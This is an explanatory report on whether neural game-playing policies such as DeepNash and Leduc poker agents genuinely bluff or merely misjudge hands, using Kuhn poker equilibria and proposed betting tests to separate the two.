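# Telling bluffs from beliefs in learned game-playing policies that have no belief module

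## What are a bluff, a belief and a belief module?

Poker and Stratego are games of imperfect information, in which each player holds cards or pieces that the opponent cannot see. Computer programs now play such games at or above the level of the best humans, and they have learned to bet on weak hands and to move weak pieces as if they were strong. Human players call this bluffing. Whether the word fits a program depends on what happens inside it. The program may represent the hand as weak and bet anyway, it may wrongly represent the hand as strong, or it may follow a learned rule that does not use the hand's strength at all.

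Some programs contain a component that estimates what the opponent holds, and an engineer can read those estimates. The harder cases are neural networks that have no such component and learn only from wins and losses. A few terms cause most of the difficulty in discussing these networks.

A *history* is the full record of a game so far, including hidden deals. The histories that look the same to one player form that player's *information set*. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with dice in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Two players roll two dice each, showing one and hiding the other. Player 2 has a hidden 5 and an open 6, and sees the opponent's open 4. Player 2's information set contains six histories, one for each value of the opponent's hidden die. For an onlooker who sees only the open dice, 36 histories are possible.

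A *policy* is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns a probability for each available action. Here the rule is a trained neural network. It returns probabilities because a predictable player gives information away. If someone bets every strong hand and no weak ones, opponents soon learn to fold when that player bets. Training usually aims at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Training is *model-free* when the agent learns only from the rewards of the games it plays, typically against itself, without using a model of the game to look ahead. It is *end-to-end* when a single network learns to map observations to actions, with no separately designed inner parts.

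### Belief states and Bayes' rule

An agent's *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden facts that Bayes' rule gives from everything it has observed. *ScrofaZero* (2021), which presents a program for the trick-taking card game Gongzhu, writes a player's belief as $p(c \mid h, \pi)$, the probability of each possible deal $c$ given the play so far, $h$, and the players' policies, $\pi$.

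To write the rule out, one needs the probability that play arrives at a given history at all. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, define this *reach probability*, $P^{\pi}(h)$, as the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and actions along the way. For an agent in information set $s$, Bayes' rule then gives

$$b(h \mid s) = \frac{P^{\pi}(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} P^{\pi}(h')}$$

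The reach probability is the product of a factor for chance, a factor for the agent's own actions and a factor for the opponent's actions. An agent that forgets nothing has made the same choices at the same points in every history of the set, so its factor cancels. This leaves the probability of the deal multiplied by the probability that the opponent would have acted this way with that deal.

In a game with a three-card deck of jack, queen and king, you hold the queen and your opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If the opponent always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three, the jack has weight 1/2 × 1/3 and the king 1/2 × 1, so the probability that the opponent holds the jack is 1/4. That probability would be zero if the opponent never bet the jack, and would stay at 1/2 if the opponent bet with every card.

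So the correct belief state always depends on the policy assumed for the opponent. A program facing an unfamiliar opponent has to assume some policy, and two programs that assume different policies can calculate different probabilities for the same card without either making an arithmetic error.

### Systems that have a belief module

A *belief module* is a component designed to compute the belief state, or draw samples from it, and pass the result to the rest of the system. ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, is organised around such estimates. They explain it with a card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In an equivalent version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every card he might have, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities announced for the player's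 actual card. Since everyone heard the announcement, everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the odds on both cards.

The state of this second game is entirely public. It consists of the public record and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card, and Brown and colleagues call it a *public belief state*. ReBeL trains its networks on such states and searches ahead from them; it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. For each player, half of the 104 probabilities describe their own card as judged by someone who can't see it. ReBeL therefore has explicit probabilities for what a well-informed opponent should think it holds.

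Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, so this bookkeeping is feasible. The card game *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two, has more than 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to model the hidden information in games of this size. In *dou dizhu*, it predicts which player holds each card. It learns from games the program plays against itself, where the true deal is recorded. During play, the program samples possible deals from this network before it searches for a move.

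A learned module only approximates the belief state. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) measured the gap over 1,000 games of a card game with hints, comparing a learned model's predictions with the exact beliefs and with a cruder estimate based only on past hints and the cards still unaccounted for. The learned model did considerably better than the cruder estimate but fell short of the exact beliefs, especially late in the game. An agent with a belief module can therefore misjudge a hand too, but an analyst can read the mistaken estimate directly from the module's output.

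### DeepNash and its bluffs

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's Flag. There are over 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces. When one piece attacks another, both players see the ranks and the lower piece leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if the Spy attacks first. Each side also has eight Scouts, which are low-value pieces of rank 2.

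In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) judged that search methods which estimate the opponent's private information become intractable at the scale of Stratego. Their program, DeepNash, uses neither search nor a belief module: "we don't build an explicit opponent model tracking belief space". It learned to place its pieces and play by playing against itself. The training algorithm rewards the network for winning but penalises it for straying too far from a reference policy, which is updated at intervals. This steers play towards a Nash equilibrium. After training, a filter removes very improbable moves and some clear mistakes, so the recorded moves reflect both the network and the filter.

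DeepNash's input, however, includes more than the visible board. It contains the true type of each of its own pieces, the last 40 moves, and the probability that each opposing piece is a Scout, a 10 and so on. It also contains a matching table for DeepNash's own pieces, with the probabilities the opponent could work out. Perolat and colleagues calculate these probabilities by counting, and assume only that the moves so far were legal, not that they made sense. For example, if no piece has shown its rank and one has just moved a single square, the probability that it is a Scout is 8/33 and the probability that it is the 10 is 1/33, because 33 of the 40 pieces can move. This is like the player in the three-card example who leaves the probability of the jack at 1/2 whatever the opponent does. If DeepNash has a sharper estimate that takes into account how a piece has behaved, it must have formed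 inside the network during training.

The reported bluffs come from games against people on Gravon, an online games site. In the first, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout to chase the opponent's 8, as a player might do with the 10. Perolat and colleagues think the opponent believed the piece was probably the 10 and lured it next to his Spy. The Scout captured the Spy. Based only on piece counts, the chasing piece was far more likely to be a Scout than the 10. But few players chase an 8 with a piece that the 8 would beat, so the chase was misleading evidence about the piece's identity.

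In the second case, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10, and the opponent attacked it with a known 8 and lost the 8. He apparently took the 10 for a lower piece, perhaps the Spy moving toward his own 10. Perolat and colleagues call this negative bluffing, which means representing a strong piece as a weak one. But DeepNash may not have misrepresented anything. The game record could have been the same if DeepNash had simply advanced its 10 and the opponent had misjudged the piece on his own.

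In the third game, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where the Scout could easily pass for a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured a 5. The capture won material and also removed a piece that could have taken the Scout and exposed it.

Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, and describe the play "in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it". The warning is fair, because the games show only that DeepNash made these moves and that the moves worked. They do not show what the network represented about the Scout while it was chasing the 8 or, strictly, what the human opponent was thinking.

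DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon and placed third, though Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left the site by then. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer in July 2025 with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The Ataraxos study appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout the match, according to the team's archive of the games, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. The probabilities it assigned to the identities of Niemeijer's hidden pieces therefore came from playing itself rather than from studying him.

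Ataraxos has a belief module, a network nearly four times the size of the one that chooses moves. But the developers trained it afterwards, on games played by the finished move network, which had learned to play without it. The move network alone scored 2095 on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Adding search raised the rating to 2148 when the hidden pieces were drawn from odds that assume random play, and to 2218 when they were drawn from the learned belief network instead. The uncertainty ranges of the last two figures overlap slightly, so the learned beliefs probably help, but it is hard to say by how much.

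The move network is also very strong by itself. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing, it won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players with no search and no belief module. The closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Strong play in a bluffing game evidently does not require a separate belief module, so the question about DeepNash matters beyond that one old system. That question would be difficult to settle by studying DeepNash itself. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind, which built DeepNash, for a match, DeepMind replied that the code no longer works, whereas the code for Ataraxos is public.

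### Three explanations of a bet on a weak hand

When the Scout chased the 8, some internal information in the network determined the move, in the sense that changing that information would change what the agent does. This report calls it the action-guiding state. If that state encodes the piece as a Scout, and the agent chases because opponents tend to retreat, then the chase is a *bluff*. A bluff is an action that represents a hand or piece as stronger or weaker than it is, taken while the agent's action-guiding state correctly encodes the true strength.

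If that state instead represents the piece as something like a 10, DeepNash made a mistake that happened to win a Spy. In poker terms this is a *misjudged hand*, a bet on a weak hand made because the action-guiding state represents the hand as strong. This can happen even though the program's input lists its own pieces correctly, because correct information can be lost or garbled before it affects a decision. Training corrects such errors only to the extent that they make the program lose games.

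The remaining possibility is that the network follows a learned rule that uses no estimate. Training may have led it to tend to advance any unrevealed piece towards an exposed 8, because that worked well enough on average over millions of games. A probe (a small model trained to read a chosen fact from the network's activations) might still find the piece's rank elsewhere in the network, even if the rank had no influence on this move. The chase would then be neither a bluff nor a misjudgement, though it would look the same to the player who lost his Spy.

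It also matters what a belief is about. An agent may have beliefs about its own hand, the opponent's hand, and what the opponent believes (second-order beliefs). DeepNash's input includes information on each: the true types of its own pieces, the odds on the opponent's pieces calculated by counting, and the odds the opponent would calculate the same way for DeepNash's pieces. The designers supplied this information, but the policy might not use it when choosing a given move.

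Whether a player is bluffing depends only on what it believes about its own strength, not on what it believes about the opponent. The two beliefs are fairly easy to separate in Stratego, because a Scout ranks 2 whatever pieces the other side has. They are harder to separate in poker, where a pair of nines is strong against some ranges of opposing hands and weak against others. An agent can see its own cards perfectly and still misjudge their strength because it misjudges what the opponent holds. The distinction is clear again when the hand is plainly the worst possible. A player who knows he holds nothing and bets is still bluffing even if he is badly wrong about the opponent, who will never fold.

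## Can a policy bluff at the right rate without believing anything?

An agent can bet its worst hand exactly as often as game theory prescribes without knowing that the hand is bad. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, is small enough to check this completely.

### The game and its equilibria

Kuhn introduced the game in 1950 in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reducing poker to a form he could solve by hand. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players antes one chip and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player then bets one chip or checks, which means passing without a bet.

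If the first player bets, the second player can fold and lose the ante, or call by putting in a chip too, and the player with the higher card wins the pot. If the first player checks, the second player can also check, and the player with the higher card wins the other's ante. Or the second player can bet, and the first player must then fold or call.

Calling with the jack can't win, and folding the king gives up a certain win. Kuhn cut the first player's complete plans from 27 to 8 and the second player's from 64 to 4 by removing plans that were never better than some alternative. Infinitely many equilibria remain, and they differ only in $a$, the probability that the first player bets the jack, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The table gives the probability of betting or calling with each card.

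| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First player opens with a bet | $a$ | 0 | $3a$ |
| First player has checked and calls a bet | 0 | $1/3 + a$ | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second player has only one equilibrium policy. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand for every value of $a$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which learning algorithms kept drifting along this family of equilibria. The equilibrium at the $a = 1/3$ end of the family, where the first player always bets the king, will matter most below. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) also uses it as the reference equilibrium for testing a poker agent.

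### Why the queen and the jack are indifferent

The previous section's example of a queen facing a bet came from this game, at $a = 1/3$. The probability of the jack is the same in the other equilibria, because $a$ cancels:

$$P(\text{jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot a}{\tfrac12 \cdot a + \tfrac12 \cdot 3a} = \frac14$$

for every $a$ above zero. (At $a = 0$ the first player never opens with a bet, and the rule gives no answer.) The pot holds three chips, two antes and the bet, and a call costs one. Compared with folding, calling therefore gains 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. Counting the ante, the queen loses one chip on average either way.

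With the jack, the first player loses one chip on average whether they bet or check. If they bet, half the time the opponent has the king and calls, and the first player loses two chips. The other half of the time the opponent has the queen and calls one time in three, so the bet averages 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. Averaging the two cases gives −1. If the first player checks, an opponent with the queen also checks and wins the ante, while an opponent with the king bets and the first player folds, so the result is −1 either way. Betting the jack does better than checking only when the opponent folds a queen. Poker players call this part of a bet's value *fold equity*, and in equilibrium it exactly offsets the extra chip lost when the opponent calls with a king or queen.

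The one-to-three ratio of jack bets to king bets holds because departing from it changes the second player's best response with a queen. If the first player bets the jack more often, the second player does best to call with the queen every time, and each jack bet then loses two chips. If the first player bets the jack less often, the second player does best to fold the queen every time, and a jack bet then loses only half a chip on average, which is better than checking. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, derives the same response in a variant where a check leads straight to a comparison of cards. Rewards can therefore correct the bluffing rate in both directions without either player working out the 1/4.

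In *The Curvature Shadow*, Leal (2026) ran DeepNash's learning rule on Kuhn poker without a neural network. This produced a table with one row of action probabilities for each of the game's twelve information sets, six per player. The policy bets the jack with probability 0.180 and is an equilibrium to within rounding error. Training weighted each possible opposing card by the chance of meeting it, which amounts to Bayes' rule, but the finished table doesn't store those weights.

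Leal also varied how strongly the rule pulls play towards its reference policy. In the settings where play settled, the rate of betting with a jack ranged from about 0.179 to 0.189, and every result was still an equilibrium. With the weakest pull, play cycled and never settled. So two policy tables can bluff at different rates, both correct, because they were trained with different pull strengths.

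### Three players with the same behaviour

Now fix $a = 1/3$. The first player should bet a jack one time in three, never bet a queen and always bet a king. If it checks and the opponent bets, it should always fold a jack and call with a queen two times in three. Here are three players that do this.

The *lookup table* stores these probabilities in rows, finds the row for the player's card and the betting so far, and draws a random number. It has to distinguish the three cards to find the row, but nothing in it ranks them, and it would work just as well if the cards carried three meaningless symbols. The row for the jack correctly records which card the player holds, but it doesn't record that the hand is weak, because a card is weak only by comparison with the others and the table makes no comparison.

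The *bluffing policy* is a network that bets the jack one time in three, even though the state that guides its actions correctly represents the jack as the lowest card.

The *misreading policy* is a network whose internal noise makes it misread one jack in three as a king. It reads queens and kings correctly. It reads its card once, at the deal, and keeps that reading for the whole hand. It always bets when it reads a king and never when it reads a jack or a queen, so it bluffs only when it misreads a jack. The noise is independent of the opponent's card and of earlier hands.

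Only the bluffing policy bluffs in the sense defined earlier. The misreading policy misjudges its hand, and the lookup table follows a rule without estimating hand strength. Kuhn used a simpler definition, in which "bluffing means betting with a 1", his lowest card. By that definition, all three bluff equally often. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) likewise describes the game's equilibria as containing "some elements of deceptive behavior". Such descriptions are adequate for solving the game, but they don't specify what happens inside a player.

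To prove that no record of play separates the three, give the observer every advantage. The record shows both cards in every hand, including the hands that end with a fold, along with all the actions and payments. The probability of one such record is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{record}) = P(\text{deal}) \times P(\text{first player's actions}) \times P(\text{second player's actions})$$

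The deal does not depend on which of the three players sits in the first seat. The second player's choices can depend only on its own card and what it has seen, so their probability is also the same for any given record. Only the first player's actions remain, and their probabilities, given the card and the opponent's actions, are as follows.

| First player's actions | Jack | Queen | King |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
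| Bets | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks, and the opponent checks | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks, then folds to a bet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Checks, then calls a bet | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The lookup table and the bluffing policy have these numbers by construction. The misreading policy mistakes a jack for a king with probability 1/3 and bets. It reads the jack correctly with probability 2/3, in which case it checks, then folds if the opponent bets. This reproduces the jack's column, and the other two columns match because the policy reads those cards correctly.

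Every possible record of a hand therefore has the same probability under all three players. The same is true of a match of many hands, because the probabilities multiply. This holds even if the opponent adapts from hand to hand, because the histories it adapts to are equally likely whichever player it faces. No statistical test on the records can therefore identify the player better than guessing, however long the match is and whoever the opponent is.

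Kuhn's solution contains a similar fact, though it doesn't mention beliefs. He first described a player as drawing a complete plan for all three cards before each hand, and found twelve basic ways of mixing such plans optimally. Several of these mixtures lead to identical play, including two at $a = 1/3$. In one, every plan that includes betting the jack also includes calling with the queen, while in the other, every plan that includes betting the jack includes folding the queen. Because a player holds only one card per hand, an observer can't tell from the cards and bets which mixture is in use.

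The three players also earn the same amount against every opponent, so rewards don't push training to correct the misreading. They might even sustain it. If the network misread jacks less often, opponents would learn to fold their queens, and a misread jack would earn more than a correctly read one. If it misread them more often, opponents would call with every queen, and each misread jack would lose two chips. The rewards that set the bluffing policy's betting rate could in principle set the misreading policy's error rate at the same one in three.

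Both networks are hypothetical, and a fault this neat may never arise in practice. The example only needs to be possible, because the claim was that correct bluffing rates require a correct view of the hand.

### A second decision can expose the misreading

The match at $a = 1/3$ depends on the first player always betting the king in that equilibrium, which means the misreading policy never checks a card that it reads as a king. At $a = 1/6$, the equilibrium player bets the king only half the time. This player also bets the jack one time in six and, after checking the queen, calls a bet half the time.

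The misreading policy can still match the opening bets. It takes one jack in three for a king, as before, and now bets half of what it takes for kings. It therefore bets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of its jacks. But it also checks another 1/6 of its jacks while taking them for kings, and it checks the 2/3 that it reads correctly. Altogether it checks 5/6 of them. If the opponent then bets, the policy calls with the jacks it takes for kings, because nobody folds a king. Its probability of calling is

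$$\frac{1/6}{1/6 + 2/3} = \frac15$$

The bluffing policy identifies its jack correctly and never calls with it. For any $a$, the same calculation gives the misreading policy a calling rate of $(1 - 3a)/(3(1 - a))$, which is zero only at $a = 1/3$. At $a = 0.180$, the value in Leal's table, the calling rate would be about 19%.

The error now loses chips. An equilibrium opponent that bets against a jack always has the king, since it checks its queens. The misreading policy makes its losing call in one hand out of 36 and loses an extra chip each time. Its average loss rises from 1/18 to 1/12 of a chip per hand, which gives training a signal to remove the fault. An observer would also notice the fault soon, because a single call with a jack rules out the bluffing policy, and the chance of seeing no such call in 100 hands is about 6%.

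This test separates two mechanisms, and a small change to either would make it fail. If the misreading policy reread its card correctly before the second decision, it would fold the jack just as the bluffing policy does. A lookup table with 1/6 and 1/5 in the jack's two rows would behave exactly like the original misreading policy. So a call with the jack is evidence against the bluffing policy as described, but it doesn't show that the caller mistook the card for a king or had any belief about what it was.

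### Where the beliefs in the theory come from

Game theorists attach beliefs to players in games like this, which may seem to conflict with the result. Ohio State University's lecture *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* covers a close variant in which the first player must either bet or fold. It describes the first player as bluffing with "what he knows is a losing hand" and gives each player explicit probabilities for the other's card. A player who holds the middle card and faces a bet again assigns probability 1/4 to a bluff. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is by definition a set of policies and a set of beliefs. Each action must be best given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

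However, the theorist calculates these beliefs from the policies. As Strass notes, anyone who has a full set of policies can construct a matching set of beliefs. The procedure gives a lookup table and a network the same beliefs if their action probabilities match, because it takes no other input from them. It also cannot represent a misread card. Information sets sort the game by the card each player holds, so the theory treats every player as knowing its own card. The calculation therefore includes the misreading policy only as a player that bets the jack one time in three.

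Even a player with correct beliefs can't work out the right rate from them alone. A first player holding the jack knows that betting and checking both earn −1, which gives no reason to bet one time in three rather than always or never. Likewise, when a player holding the queen faces a bet and the probability that the opponent has the jack is 1/4, calling every time is as good as calling one time in three. The right rates are those that leave the opponent with no profitable reply. Training can find them by adjusting action probabilities directly, as it did in Leal's table.

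Matching the equilibrium bluffing rate is therefore no evidence of belief. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, and at $a = 1/3$ every record of play is equally probable under all three. The rate is good evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, which is what it was trained to be. To learn whether the policy believes its jack is a jack, one has to look inside the network or change the rules so that a player who knows it holds a jack should act differently from one who mistakes the jack for a king.

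## Which betting tests separate a bluff from a misjudged hand?

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025), a study of poker-playing programs, defines a bluff as a bet with a hand that is probably weaker than the hands an opponent would call with, made to win the pot "by inducing folds rather than by holding the best cards". A game log shows whether the hand was weak but not the purpose of the bet, and researchers who count bluffs tend to leave the purpose out. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games never even formally defined deception.

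### How researchers have counted bluffs

In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained small networks to play Lerpa, a game in which four players each hold three cards and decide in turn whether to play or fold. Those who play compete for three tricks, and a player who wins none pays a penalty. In one deal, an agent named Randy decided first and played a poor hand. Roderick folded a much better hand, and AIden, who held the best hand, played and took all three tricks. Hurwitz and Marwala repeated the deal while the agents kept learning. When Randy eventually folded, Roderick immediately began to play, so the researchers concluded that Randy had been bluffing.

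The repetition shows that Roderick's choice depended on Randy's, but not why Randy played. Randy's network estimated the chance of winning each number of tricks, and he took the action with the highest expected return, apart from occasional random exploration. The network may have overestimated the chance that one low trump and the lead would win a trick, until several losses of three chips corrected the estimate. But a bluffer would also have stopped playing the hand after learning that AIden would never fold.

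Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, made a much larger count. In their version of Leduc, two players each get one private card from a 52-card deck. After a round of betting, the dealer reveals one public card, and a second round follows. A private card that pairs the public card beats any that doesn't. Otherwise the higher card wins, and suits break ties.

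One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no belief module and learns from rewards alone how much each action is likely to earn. The other used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which works through the game tree, shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more, and stores the result in a table. The two trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for evaluation.

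The simpler of two bluff detectors scores each hand as four times the card's rank plus a number for its suit, with 1,000 added for a pair. It counts any raise with a score of 32 or less as an attempted bluff, and as a successful one if the opponent folds at once. The cut-off includes every unpaired card from the 2 to the 9, or 8 of the 13 ranks, so an agent that raised at random in the first round would have 62% of its raises counted as bluffs. Some of these cards aren't weak. Before the public card appears, a 9 outranks at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold.

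Začiragić and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $s(h)$ be the strength of hand $h$, $\mu$ the probabilities an observer would give to the player's possible hands after seeing action $a$ and the public facts, and $u$ the expected winnings. The action is a bluff if

$$s(h) < \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim \mu}[s(h')] \quad \text{and} \quad u(h,a) > u(h,a_{\text{passive}})$$

For an action to count as a bluff, the hand must be weaker than an observer would infer from the action, and the action must be worth more than checking or calling. Computing $\mu$ in full took too much computation, so the second detector compares each hand with the hands that led to the same action in the same situation. A pair counts as misrepresented if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average for pairs. The same test applies to unpaired cards, except that where over 70% of raises came from pairs,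 every unpaired raise counts as misrepresented. Payoffs stand in for expected winnings.

Read strictly, the second condition excludes textbook bluffs. In the equilibria of Kuhn poker, betting with the jack has no higher expected value than checking, so it would not count as a bluff.

CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both detectors, and the stricter detector counted fewer for each agent. The success rates were close. CFR's bluffs succeeded 36% of the time under the simple detector and 37% under the stricter one, while DQN's succeeded 34% and 39% of the time. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffs more because an equilibrium player must stay unpredictable, but they also say that the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. Their version of CFR also trained against DQN rather than against itself, so its extra raises may have been good responses to how DQN played.

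Neither detector uses the agent's own estimate of its hand. Suppose a network mistakes an unpaired 4 for a king and raises. The card scores below 32, it is weaker than the hands that usually raise, and the raise may well earn more than a call because opponents often fold. If the opponent folds, the log records a successful bluff. The success rate can't distinguish the mistake from a bluff either, because the opponent sees only the raise.

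The choice of cut-off matters too. In an earlier thesis on the six-card game, *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em*, Začiragić (2025) counted every raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. By this count, DQN bluffed more than CFR, the reverse of the later result. DQN made over 13,000 such raises with each of the two queens and nearly 9,000 with each of the two jacks, so about three in five of its counted bluffs used a queen. But a queen is the median card in that deck, and before the public card appears it has an even chance against a random opposing card. Začiragić acknowledges that the rule may have counted noise as bluffing.

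*Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, counts a bet as a possible bluff if it comes after the first public cards are dealt and the hand has less than a 35% chance of winning. Another language model then judges whether a sample of those bets were intentional bluffs, so that a model gets less credit for bets that "coincidentally produce bluff-shaped action logs". A network that outputs only action probabilities provides no reasoning for a judge to read, so the evidence has to come from how its bets change with the situation.

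### What a bet is worth if the hand is weak or seems strong

Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips in the last round and the agent can bet $B$ or check. A check leads straight to a showdown, which the agent wins with probability $w$. If the agent bets, the opponent folds with probability $f$, whatever they hold, and otherwise calls. Compared with checking, the bet gains

$$\Delta = f(1-w)P + (1-f)(2w-1)B$$

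The first term is fold equity, and the second is the expected profit or loss on the extra chips when the opponent calls. An agent that chooses the better action uses its own estimate of $w$, which may be wrong. The table gives the value of betting a hopeless hand, with a pot of two and a bet of one as in Kuhn poker.

| Chance that the opponent folds | Agent knows the hand always loses | Agent thinks the hand always wins |
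| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

A bluff gains value as the opponent folds more often. If the agent instead mistakes its hand for a sure winner, it should value the bet less as folds increase, because it expects to win more when called. Against an opponent who never folds, the bluffing agent should therefore not bet, while the mistaken agent should. Real opponents fold weak hands more readily than strong ones, but a hand that always loses will lose whichever hands they call with.

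A milder mistake, such as giving a hopeless hand a 40% chance of winning, is harder to catch because the agent should still bet more against opponents who fold more, as a bluffer would. It should start betting once they fold more than one time in seven, whereas an agent that knows the hand is hopeless should wait until they fold more than one time in three. But an agent that starts early could equally be overestimating how often they fold. Forbidding folds removes this ambiguity, because the fold probability is then zero and a bet pays only if the agent is more likely than not to win.

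### Changing the agent's own card

The easiest test is to keep the betting history the same, replace the agent's card and record the new action probabilities. This works on a trained policy because the card is part of its input. If the probabilities change, the card influences the action.

How betting changes with hand strength is more informative. In Kuhn poker at $a = 1/3$, the first player bets some jacks, no queens and all kings. Ordinary noise in judging strength should produce more bets on queens than on jacks, because a queen is closer to a king. Betting the worst and best hands while checking the middle ones is therefore evidence against that kind of noise. It isn't evidence against every misjudgement, because the misreading policy of the previous section confuses only jacks with kings and reproduces the pattern exactly.

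In Leduc, by contrast, the simple detector counts more CFR bluffs as the card rises from the 2 to the 9, while DQN's cluster between the 3 and the 6. Začiragić and colleagues interpret CFR's pattern as bluffing with hands that still have some chance of winning. But an agent that raises more often as its card improves would produce the same rise. Telling the two apart would require the raise rate per opportunity for every card up to the ace, to see whether it dips for middling cards.

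### Taking away the option to fold

In Kuhn poker, a player who knows it holds the jack has no reason to bet if the opponent must call, because betting loses two chips and checking loses only one. A player who mistakes the jack for a king should still bet.

This test would fail on a finished policy if nothing in its input indicates that folding is now illegal. The policy would bet the jack as often as before, whether it was bluffing or had misjudged its hand.

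One remedy is to train a single agent on both versions of the game, with an input that indicates which rule applies. Such training takes little compute for small games. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) provides Kuhn and Leduc poker in a form that researchers can modify and run in parallel. With 10,000 games running at once, even the slowest game in the collection produces about 20 million steps a second.

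However, the training may remove the fault that the test is meant to find. An agent that misreads one jack in three as a king loses an extra chip in one forced-call hand out of nine, but the same misreading costs it nothing in the ordinary game at $a = 1/3$. The new agent therefore has an incentive to read its card correctly that the old one lacked, so a good result for the new agent doesn't show that the old one read its card correctly.

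A lookup table could also pass this test, because training would fill in one row for the jack when folding is legal and another for when it isn't. A better test would train the agent on the forced-call rule with only some of the ranks in 52-card Leduc, then test it with the others. A table would have no trained entries for those combinations. If a network stops raising with low cards it has never held under this rule, it is probably using something like a common scale of strength. If it keeps raising, it may lack such a scale, or it may have failed to apply the new rule to unfamiliar cards.

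### Closing calls

Ordinary poker includes decisions without fold equity. A closing call ends the betting and sends the hand to a showdown, so the caller can win only with the better cards. With the same pot and bet as before, calling is profitable if the chance of winning exceeds $B/(P+2B)$, which is 1/4 in Kuhn poker. These decisions occur in normal play, so a frozen policy was trained on them and the test needs no new rule.

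An agent that bets a weak hand because the opponent might fold should itself fold when calling would end the betting, while an agent that overrates the hand should call. The opponent's bet also gives the agent information about the opponent's hand, so the comparison is clearest when the agent's hand can't beat anything the opponent could hold. In 52-card Leduc, the 2 of clubs is such a hand when the public card doesn't pair it. A second-round raise with it can win only if the opponent folds, and a call that ends the betting always loses.

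If an agent often raises the 2 of clubs there and almost never makes a closing call with it, a lasting misjudgement of the card is unlikely to explain the raises. Frequent calls would count against bluffing, although a poorly trained rule that calls too much could also produce them. The test can't rule out a table with the right numbers in both rows, or an agent that misreads the card once and reads it correctly later. Začiragić and colleagues logged the actions this comparison needs, but they analysed responses to bluffs by betting round, not by the caller's card.

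*Poker Arena*, by contrast, uses a bluffing score that rises with the share of calls made on hands with less than a 35% chance of winning, relative to the share of bets and raises made on such hands. In its worked example, the model Grok has a weak hand in 10.5% of its calls and 5.5% of its bets and raises. Those calls raise its score, though an agent that overrates weak hands would make them too. Some of the calls are surely correct, since calling a bet of half the pot needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and a call before the last round leaves room for a later bluff. The example also contains only six bluff attempts, well below the 20 the benchmark requires for full confidence.

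Lerpa allows a similar comparison, because the last player to decide can't make anyone else fold. If Randy played poor hands mainly when others had yet to decide, that would support Hurwitz and Marwala's interpretation better than the single repeated deal does. The comparison would have to hold the number of active opponents fixed, since a late player also knows how many have stayed in.

### Opponents who fold more or less often

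According to the table above, an agent that knows its hand is hopeless should bet it against frequent folders and check it against frequent callers. To do so, the agent must be able to tell the two kinds of opponent apart. The Leduc agents' input contains the visible cards, the chips and the betting in the current hand, but no record of earlier hands. A policy with this input is in the same position against a new opponent with different habits as it is under an unannounced rule. It will bet at its old rate until the new opponent's actions lead to a different situation within the hand.

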